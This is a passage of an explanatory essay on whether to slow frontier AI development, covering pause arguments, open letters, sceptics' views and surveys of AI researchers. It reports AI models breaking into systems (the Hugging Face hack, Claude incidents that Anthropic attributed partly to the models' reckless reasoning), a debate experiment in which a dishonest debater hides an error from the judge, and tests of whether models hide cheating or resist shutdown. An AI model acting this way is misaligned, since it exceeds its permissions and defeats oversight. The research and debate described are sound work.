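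The people who want a halt disagree with him and Amodei here. A slowdown still leads to superintelligence, at a date set mostly by how fast the companies can go under the new rules, while a halt lasts until people know how to control it, which may never happen.

### Building while the safety research continues

People who would keep building AI generally don't defend racing. Pachocki, who makes the best case for continuing and one of the best for slowing down, calls racing forward at all costs absurd.

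He observes that progress on safety has usually come along with progress in AI generally. Training on human ratings, for instance, was an alignment technique that also made early chatbots useful. Researchers could monitor models' written reasoning only once models reasoned in writing. He also thinks people are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of how training generalises to new situations any time soon without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, a company that stopped building would give up some of its best chances of making AI safe.

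His strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is defence. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and defenders will need models at least as good to secure hospitals, banks and power grids. If the careful companies stop, a careless one that keeps going will have the most capable model.

Amodei gives another reason to stay at the frontier, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. A careful company can therefore improve the others by competing with them, and Amodei says it does this best when it is ahead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable",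 partly because authoritarian states might build it first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing to superintelligence induces others to race there too. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks spreading them is poor compensation for the extra speed. He also picks up a concession in a footnote of Amodei's, that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. That makes the case for leading a good deal weaker than the case for taking part.

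The claim that rivals would build the same models anyway has a different weakness, which is that every company can make it. If three companies each keep going because they expect the other two to, all three are right, but partly because they all reason this way. The argument could still be sound for any one of them. But it is also a reason to seek an agreement between them, and a company that makes the argument should want one.

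Irving thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should leave to work for governments, because the companies already employ so many that one more adds relatively little. He grants that it would probably be bad if they all left at once. The UK's AI Security Institute, where he was chief scientist, has more trouble hiring senior researchers than junior ones, so an experienced person who moved there might make a large difference.

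### Whether extra time makes AI safer

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed it in 2023. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

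This is a good argument for slowing down, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety research needs ever newer models. If researchers can keep learning from current models almost endlessly, they could learn a lot during a halt. The argument about 2023 also applies only to research on models. Researchers might not have learned much about deceptive agents during a pause then, but governments could have used the time to work out how to inspect data centres or verify a treaty, which doesn't require a capable model.

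Irving is less sure than Amodei that lessons from current models will carry over to superintelligence. Irving told 80,000 Hours that they were already arguing about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, when Amodei thought a model trained on enough good behaviour would generalise to good behaviour as it grew. Irving expects something to change once models become more capable than the humans who grade them.

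He compares this to training a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength, which is in effect what a human grader is. The program soon learns moves that beat only that opponent, and it loses badly to a stronger one.

His other example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. Its developers had trained it fairly successfully to answer factual questions without saying racist things, but when they then trained it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems. The example shows that good behaviour can fail to carry over to a new kind of task. It doesn't show how often this will happen in a much more capable system, since Sparrow was far weaker than current models and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better.

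One safety experiment he describes used people instead of AI models, so it bears directly on whether safety research needs frontier models. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had pairs of human debaters argue about the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. The researchers wanted to know whether honest debaters would win, since the same method might let people supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Over several rounds, Barnes found flaws in the rules and fixed them, until she reached one that nobody could fix. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. The honest debater could only insist that there was a mistake, which isn't very persuasive.

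Irving says researchers still have no good solution, and he thinks other methods in which models help to supervise models are likely to meet the same problem. Researchers found this important obstacle without a frontier model, which counts against the strongest form of Pachocki's argument. But they haven't solved it in the years since, so another year or two may not be enough. Irving wants far more effort put into theory, where researchers can try to prove whether a method works in a simplified setting. He says the companies do hardly any of this work.

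### Whether one company's restraint changes anything

Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its rivals and stops for six months. If the rivals carry on at the same speed, they catch up after three months and then pass it. The frontier ends up three months behind where it would have been, and a less cautious company may now be leading. The leader can't delay the frontier by more than its own lead unless another company pauses too.

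A short lead also limits the use of safer methods. If a training run normally takes two months and a safer method is three times slower, the run takes six months, and the extra four are more than the whole lead. Irving thinks even a little government pressure could let companies in this position choose the slower method without falling behind.

By Rodriguez's account, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in August to tighten security and do more tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its coming model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. After the pause, the testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A year earlier, the company had changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its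 own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Irving thinks an agreement among fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and a few national leaders, would be enough to slow frontier AI development. A company that slowed down by itself might bring the others a lot closer to agreeing, because it would have taken a stand. He says no chief executive wants to hear this, and that the argument for acting only together is "very convenient" for them. He has also shown sympathy for their position, saying in a 2024 TIME profile that even companies that want to put safety ahead of economic pressure aren't in a position to do so easily.

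Events after Amodei's September essay give some support to both views. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own, and Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same, so one company's example did spread. But accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than losing months of progress. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither had endorsed the full plan. Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies.

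Commercial pressure makes agreement harder. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for new DNA techniques, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Anthropic and OpenAI look more like Boeing, since both are trying to dominate a market before going public.

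Governments are also racing each other. Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. It had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and says that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the US, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. China has little reason to help the US stay ahead, even if Amodei is right that the US can safely slow down only while it leads. Irving thinks that any workable agreement would need inspections, and that everyone would have to accept some unfairness between the companies it covers.

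### Five open letters and what a signature means

Since 2015, worried researchers have made their requests in five widely signed public letters. These requests differ greatly, although news reports often treat the letters as one growing campaign.

| Letter | Request | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence, January 2015 | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial | More than 8,000 people, including Stephen Hawking, Musk and many leading AI researchers | Musk gave $10 million for such research, and the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million in grants that year |
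| Pause Giant AI Experiments, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, by government order if necessary | More than 30,000 people, including Bengio, Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell | No leading company paused, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei | Britain announced an international AI safety summit the next month, though the statement's influence on it is unclear |
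| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | More than 100,000 people, including Hinton, Bengio and many public figures from outside AI | The leading companies kept building, and Amodei rejected a halt a year later |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI | 1,171 frontier-company employees at first, later more than 1,200 | Amodei called for an actual slowdown, Trump rejected one, and the White House moved to set up an incident hotline with China |

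Altman and Amodei signed the May 2023 statement, which committed their companies to nothing, but neither had signed the letter two months earlier that called for a pause covering their training runs. Company heads more readily agree that a risk deserves priority than agree on what their companies should give up. The 2015 letter had the clearest practical result, probably because it mainly called for research, which a single donor could fund.

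People signed the pause letter for different reasons. After it appeared, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, approached its first hundred signatories and interviewed some of them for *Why They're Worried* (2023). Relatively few of those interviewed were mainly afraid that AI would soon threaten humanity itself. Many worried more about companies competing to release products quickly, and about the disinformation, bad advice or concentration of power that might follow. Many also doubted that a six-month pause would happen or achieve much, and some of them signed to get the attention of the public and regulators.

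Many people who signed the pause letter were not endorsing the loss-of-control argument, and not all of them expected a pause. Struckman and Kupiec interviewed only early signatories who agreed to talk, so the interviews can't show what proportion of the 30,000 held each view. But a handful of clear cases is enough to show that people signed the same text for very different reasons.

The comments some signatories attached to *Pacing the Frontier* vary in much the same way. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and has to slow down together to survive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary, and wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for it before the government got involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who isn't American, stressed that a US-backed effort mattered for the liberties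 of the free world. The July page listed 76 such comments, so at least 1,095 signatories gave no reason there.

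## The case that extreme AI risk is overstated or draws attention from other harms

Sceptics disagree among themselves about as much as the signatories do. Some deny that AI could plausibly take over. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks such fears are overblown. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026).

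Others expect AI to do serious damage but think extinction is the wrong thing to talk about. Mediafax, reporting on a panel that WIRED assembled in November 2026, gives two examples. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, warns of catastrophic failures if AI models help run nuclear systems. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor thinks AI could give hackers a temporary advantage over defenders in the next few years. Khlaaf and Kapoor already accept that AI is dangerous, so listing its dangers doesn't answer them. They disagree with researchers worried about extreme risks over which dangers deserve the effort and what kind of effort works.

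### A technology that takes decades to spread

Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, wrote the best-known sceptical essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their "normal" technologies include transformative ones such as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades.

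O'Reilly, in *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?*, quotes Narayanan on why adopting AI takes so long. Researchers improve what models can do, companies turn the models into products, and early users find out what the products are good for and how they fail. Then whole industries, and sometimes laws, have to adapt, which takes longest. Factories, for example, gained little from their first attempts to switch from steam to electricity. The big gains came once owners realised they could power many small, specialised machines instead of running everything from one central engine.

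Safety concerns slow AI adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. If AI were always adopted this slowly, people would have years to notice and fix problems, and researchers would have much less reason to fear running out of time to correct them.

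The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that expects much faster progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users set the pace, not the most careful ones. Hospitals may be slow to buy sepsis software, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly with little involvement from their institutions. Counting users can exaggerate the change, though. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

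The reply's more important point is that an intelligence explosion would happen inside AI companies, which use their own newest models and don't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI's risks come mainly from deploying it, not from developing it, so the speed of research matters less. The Hugging Face hack counts against this. ABC News reports that OpenAI attributed the hack to a combination of models, including one that was still in internal testing and that no customer had adopted. This was far from a takeover, but it shows that slow adoption doesn't protect other companies from an AI company's own experiments.

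Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, incoherent. They say that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, which people also gain from technology. The AI Futures Project answers with a mock proof that no machine could be larger than a human, since size has no single measure either. A jumbo jet is still larger than a person, and a system could likewise be far better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion even if no single number captured it. But the mock proof doesn't address the point about power. Whether people equipped with AI tools could keep up with AI acting alone is an empirical question that neither side can settle by definition.

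### Resilience against restraint

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that slow adoption of AI doesn't hold criminals back. A hospital has to change how its staff work before it gets much out of AI, but an attacker can do harm without reorganising anything. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse therefore depends on whether defenders can get as much out of AI as attackers do.

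They want governments to invest in resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is disastrous. For example, a company can train its model to refuse to write scam emails, but a good scam email looks a lot like an ordinary one, and a scammer can use another model. Spam filters, browser warnings and trained staff work no matter who wrote the email, and if one fails, the others may still catch it.

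The alternative is nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Kapoor and Narayanan think this was just about workable for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get, and even then it took a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They say that AI has no equivalent of uranium and that a hostile state can match the most advanced models within months.

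Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The halt that Soares and Yudkowsky want would clearly restrict people because of harms that haven't happened yet and, where misuse is the worry, would burden companies that aren't directly responsible. It wouldn't bypass normal lawmaking if it came through a properly ratified treaty. Voluntary testing before release is much milder, and Kapoor and Narayanan think it could give defenders time to prepare if governments do it well. Their view of testing is close to that of Amodei, who wants outside evaluators inside the companies.

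The AI Futures Project thinks resilience fails against a much smarter opponent. A good password protects people from ordinary criminals, but it won't stop Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. Intelligence agencies don't rely on passwords alone, but also work hard to make sure their own staff aren't working for the enemy, which is roughly what alignment means for AI.

This comparison assumes that AI systems will become adversaries in their own right. Resilience deals with most of the danger if they remain tools. It would still help against AI adversaries, because well-defended hospitals and banks would be harder to attack, but AI systems would do much of the defending and might have the same faults as the attacker.

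Resilience also has the more ordinary problem of funding. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for it, and warn that if this continues, governments may be forced into the extraordinary measures the two men oppose.

They are the best-known critics of drastic intervention, but they support safety research, the mildest thing that worried researchers ask for. In the 2025 essay they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could help settle it. They also think probability estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to guide policy. In a July 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats one of several "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad that people were researching them.

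### How their predictions have fared

Unlike most people in this debate, Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought humans were already close to the limit of what is possible at both.

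The prediction about persuasion has held up poorly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donating isn't quite the same as acting against one's own interests, so the prediction may still be true as worded. But it assumed that trained humans are already close to the limit of how persuasive anything can be, and these results make that hard to believe.

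The evidence on forecasting is weaker. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and others who claimed to be beating the markets. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, believes them, but he co-wrote the AI Futures Project's reply, so he isn't a neutral judge. Founders whose systems lost money are also less likely to talk about it, and a profit on Kalshi can come from trading quickly or from markets unrelated to geopolitics. These stories are a reason to doubt the prediction, but a published contest against teams of good human forecasters would be much better evidence.

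The claim about jobs has held up better. In their May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who rejects their views on safety but agrees that economic growth has been average, American unemployment is below 5%, and employment is rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. Young workers may be an exception. Mediafax mentions a Stanford study that found a 19% shortfall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

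The evidence on AI research itself is the hardest to interpret. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, includes one from August 2026 that concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) give more detail in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the research questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This fits OpenAI's account, in which people still set the research priorities, but two cases can't show how long that will last.

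Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge evidence that AI agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. In May, they and three colleagues criticized Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. The group still concluded that the experiment added to that evidence.

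Even where the predictions hold, they may not show that AI is normal. The forum essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that AI resembles earlier technologies. Its author thinks some of the policy conclusions of the normal-technology view may be right anyway, because a country facing such an abnormal technology can't safely slow down its own defences.

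### LeCun on dead ends and concentrated power

LeCun's technical objection is that companies are building the wrong kind of machine. He calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He wants machines that learn how the physical world works, largely from video. He has co-founded a company to build them, so he has a financial stake in being right.

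One of his earlier arguments, from a 2023 debate at New York University, was mathematical. He pointed out that a language model writes one word at a time, and supposed that each word has some small chance *e* of introducing an error that the model never corrects. The chance that an answer of *n* words stays correct is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 words is correct about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 words less than once in 20,000 attempts. By this argument, language models should almost always fail at long tasks.

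They have turned out not to be. AI systems now complete many of the ten-hour freelance jobs in the benchmark that Christiano cited. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but models trained with reinforcement learning often correct their mistakes.

LeCun's broader claim, that current models lack something people have, is still open. He often mentions that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving cars took far more data and many years. The AI Futures Project uses the same example to argue that if a human brain can learn that fast, no law of nature stops a machine from doing so, and researchers may find out how.

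Even if LeCun is right about language models, that mostly changes when the danger arrives and what kind of machine poses it. A machine that understood the physical world and planned ahead would be closer than a chatbot to the one in the worried researchers' argument. LeCun answers that engineers can build such machines around fixed objectives and guardrails, but Wiener thought people would find it difficult to choose the right objective.

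LeCun's other objection is about who controls AI. TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because people will get nearly all their information through AI. Even without superintelligence, a few companies could influence what people believe if their assistants answered most of the world's questions.

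Bengio shares the worry about power but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He told the WIRED panel that the US and China, like the companies, are racing for dominance, and that this is a reason to slow down. LeCun favours openly released models, which anyone can run and adapt, so that no company controls them all. But nobody can recall such a model once it is out. And ownership would hardly matter if Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is right that superintelligence built with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong".

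But LeCun's concern also applies to the remedies that worried researchers propose. A treaty that lets a few governments decide who may train a large model would concentrate power over AI, and its supporters need to explain how they would prevent abuse of that power.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some critics think the warnings are meant to concentrate power. Muldowney (2026), in *AI apocalypse now?*, describes the suspicion that AI companies want regulatory capture, in which they shape their industry's rules to suit themselves. She adds that they may be exaggerating the danger before they launch their own security products. Guerrero-Saade suggests that talk of doom also helps frontier companies recruit certain kinds of people.

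Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* treats the risk as completely unquantifiable but rejects the theory that warnings about it are marketing. It argues that the warnings would be terrible advertising, because they have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public. It concedes that speaking out can help a whistleblower's career.

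People can be sincere and still support rules that benefit their employer. If every frontier developer had to pay for a $5 million audit, OpenAI could easily afford it, while a small competitor might go out of business. This would be true whether or not OpenAI's staff sincerely feared AI. The capture argument is therefore a good reason to examine how a rule affects small companies, but it isn't evidence about whether AI systems are dangerous.

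Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a related complaint, quoting the linguist Emily Bender, about how news coverage decides who counts as an expert. In Prospect's account, journalists treat industry insiders as authorities whether they promise paradise or predict doom, although both groups advertise how powerful the technology is. Outside critics get only a little space, as sceptics. This is a fair criticism of the coverage, but it is less convincing as a reply to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

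### Khlaaf and the demand for testable claims

Khlaaf objects that the extinction claim isn't stated in a way anyone can check. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning some possible observation could prove them wrong, because otherwise they resemble religious arguments. On the WIRED panel, she contrasted talk of extinction, which often comes without quantifiable evidence, with concrete technical dangers that need rigorous assessment.

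In her example, nuclear operations, an engineer knows to ask which decisions the model would influence, how often it makes mistakes, and what happens when it does. The Los Angeles Times describes a 2025 RAND report that took a similar approach to nuclear weapons. RAND's researchers concluded that AI could not currently cause the weapons to be used, because the command systems have strict safeguards. They said this conclusion would change if AI models were put into the chain of decisions or gained unauthorised access, and anyone can check whether either has happened.

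Scripps News asked worried researchers for similar detail on how AI could kill everyone. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said that a much smarter system could trick someone into building and releasing a deadly virus. Soares suggested that an AI might make new life forms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon with a doctorate in microbiology, thought that such an attempt would probably fail. He said that if it were easy, drug design would be easy too. He compared it to building with Lego without instructions, where temperature and order matter and one misplaced piece can bring the structure down.

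Xing's point makes this route to extinction less likely, at least until AI becomes much better at laboratory work. It does less to rule out permanent disempowerment, which doesn't require a lethal virus. Worried researchers also say they can't be expected to predict the exact moves of something smarter than themselves, just as a beginner can't say how a chess grandmaster will win. That is reasonable up to a point, but the beginner knows from thousands of past games that grandmasters win, and there is no such record for superintelligence.

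The individual steps of the argument can meet Khlaaf's standard more easily than the conclusion can. Researchers can test whether models hide cheating from a monitor or resist being switched off, and repeated negative results would weaken the argument. The claim that AI will kill everyone by 2036 is also technically falsifiable, but it can only be tested decisively by waiting.

### What security specialists told Coxon

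The security specialists who responded to Coxon's resignation mostly accepted his facts. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the recent incidents had "generally been security incidents". He declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own work. But he thinks better security may be a more attainable first step if the immediate problem is agents getting into systems they shouldn't touch.

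Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less reassuring. Security teams developed their methods against human attackers, who have to sleep. She said that 10,000 agents working together would eventually find a way in. HackerOne, Dinaburg's company and Anthropic all signed an open letter that OpenAI released in August 2026, so the security specialists and the frontier companies agree at least on its call for collective action on cyberdefence.

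People may disagree about what caused the break-ins. ABC News notes that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests, which supports treating the break-ins as ordinary security failures. Anthropic took much the same view in July, describing three incidents involving its Claude models mainly as operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more weight on alignment. By its account, badly configured tests gave the models the opportunity to break in, and their own biased reasoning and recklessness led them to take it.

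Better security would have helped under either explanation. But which explanation is correct affects how well security would work next time, because it stops a careless agent more reliably than one looking for a way around it.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

The most common objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told its readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial. Muldowney's article makes the same complaint about the reaction to Coxon.

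This is a claim about how people respond, so researchers can test it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

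The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about its present harms, and a third read about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Participants then rated statements about how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely that outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

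The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, their ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time.

| Rating of present harms after extinction headlines | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5 scale) | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
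| Capability (1–10 scale) | – | – | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood (1–10 scale) | – | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact (1–10 scale) | – | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

The p-values measure roughly how easily chance alone could produce a difference that large, and a common cutoff is 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few of that many tests would pass the cutoff by luck.

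Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly misses statistical significance. The larger third study didn't reproduce this fall. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect there probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the second study's looks unlikely. People in the third study also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

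The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. But participants could give every risk the highest rating, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees can hold only so many hearings. The experiments also measured opinions after a single set of headlines, and years of coverage may have a different effect.

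Hoes was careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and says that the distraction claim is untrue. That is close to right for public opinion. Testing the claim for research grants, news coverage and lawmakers' time would require comparing where the money and hours went before and after the warnings became prominent.

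## What the largest surveys of AI researchers found

Most of the people quoted so far, both critics and worried insiders, chose to speak up, so their views may not be typical of AI researchers. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, has surveyed large numbers of researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI).

### Who gets an invitation

AI Impacts invites researchers based on their publications, regardless of their views on risk. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to researchers with recent papers at NeurIPS or ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, found that researchers from the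 new venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two.

AI Impacts does not mention danger in the invitation. In 2023 it described the topic as "the future of AI progress", according to its *FAQ* about its methods. It pays respondents, usually $50, to attract people who have no special interest in the subject but will spend 15 minutes on the survey for the money. It also sends many reminders.

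Letting respondents select themselves can make a large difference to a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from ESPAI's. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similar was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among ESPAI's respondents in 2023. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later, but much of the gap is probably due to the audience having selected itself.

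To keep the survey short, AI Impacts shows each person a random selection of the questions. It also writes several versions of the important questions and randomly gives each respondent one of them, to see how much the wording matters. This is why one of the extinction questions got only 655 answers in a survey of 2,778 people; the others never saw it. In 2023, 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey, compared with 73% in 2022.

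### Two ways of asking about the worst outcomes

AI Impacts asks about extreme outcomes in two ways, and the results are easy to mix up.

The first question, which every respondent gets, concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), ESPAI's term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming HLMI will exist at some point, respondents divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

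The second question doesn't mention HLMI and has three versions, and each respondent gets one of them. In the general version, respondents give the probability of "future AI advances" leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In another, they consider only cases where the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third is the general version with a 100-year limit.

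| Version of the extinction question, 2023 | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Caused by inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The mean is the total divided by the number of answers. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 17.2%. If the most worried researcher changes her answer to 20%, the mean drops to 7.2% and the median stays at 5%.

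The real answers to the general version are lopsided in the same way, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023. The median is the middle researcher's answer, while a minority who are very worried pull up the mean. A writer could therefore correctly cite either 5% or 16% as the researchers' estimate, based on answers from the same 1,321 people.

In 2023, the mean probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the general extinction question. One possible reason is that respondents to the HLMI question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so raising the figure for the worst one meant lowering others. Another is that the extinction question explicitly includes disempowerment, which some respondents may not have thought of when they read "extremely bad".

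Neither question measures extinction alone. AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and says that some respondents wrote in other kinds of catastrophe. So a headline that describes the 5% as the chance of everyone dying overstates what at least some of these researchers believe.

### Results from 2016 to 2024

The figures below for the first three rounds come mainly from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from a detailed report by Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site. The 2016 response rate comes from that round's paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). A dash marks a figure missing from these sources.

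| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI, median / mean | Extinction or disempowerment (general version), median / mean | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% / – | Not asked | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% / 14% | 5% / – | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% / 9% | 5% / 16.2% | 70% |
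| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | – | 10% / 18.3% | 72% |

(Portfolio gives 2059 as the HLMI date from the 2022 round, a year earlier than Grace and colleagues do.)

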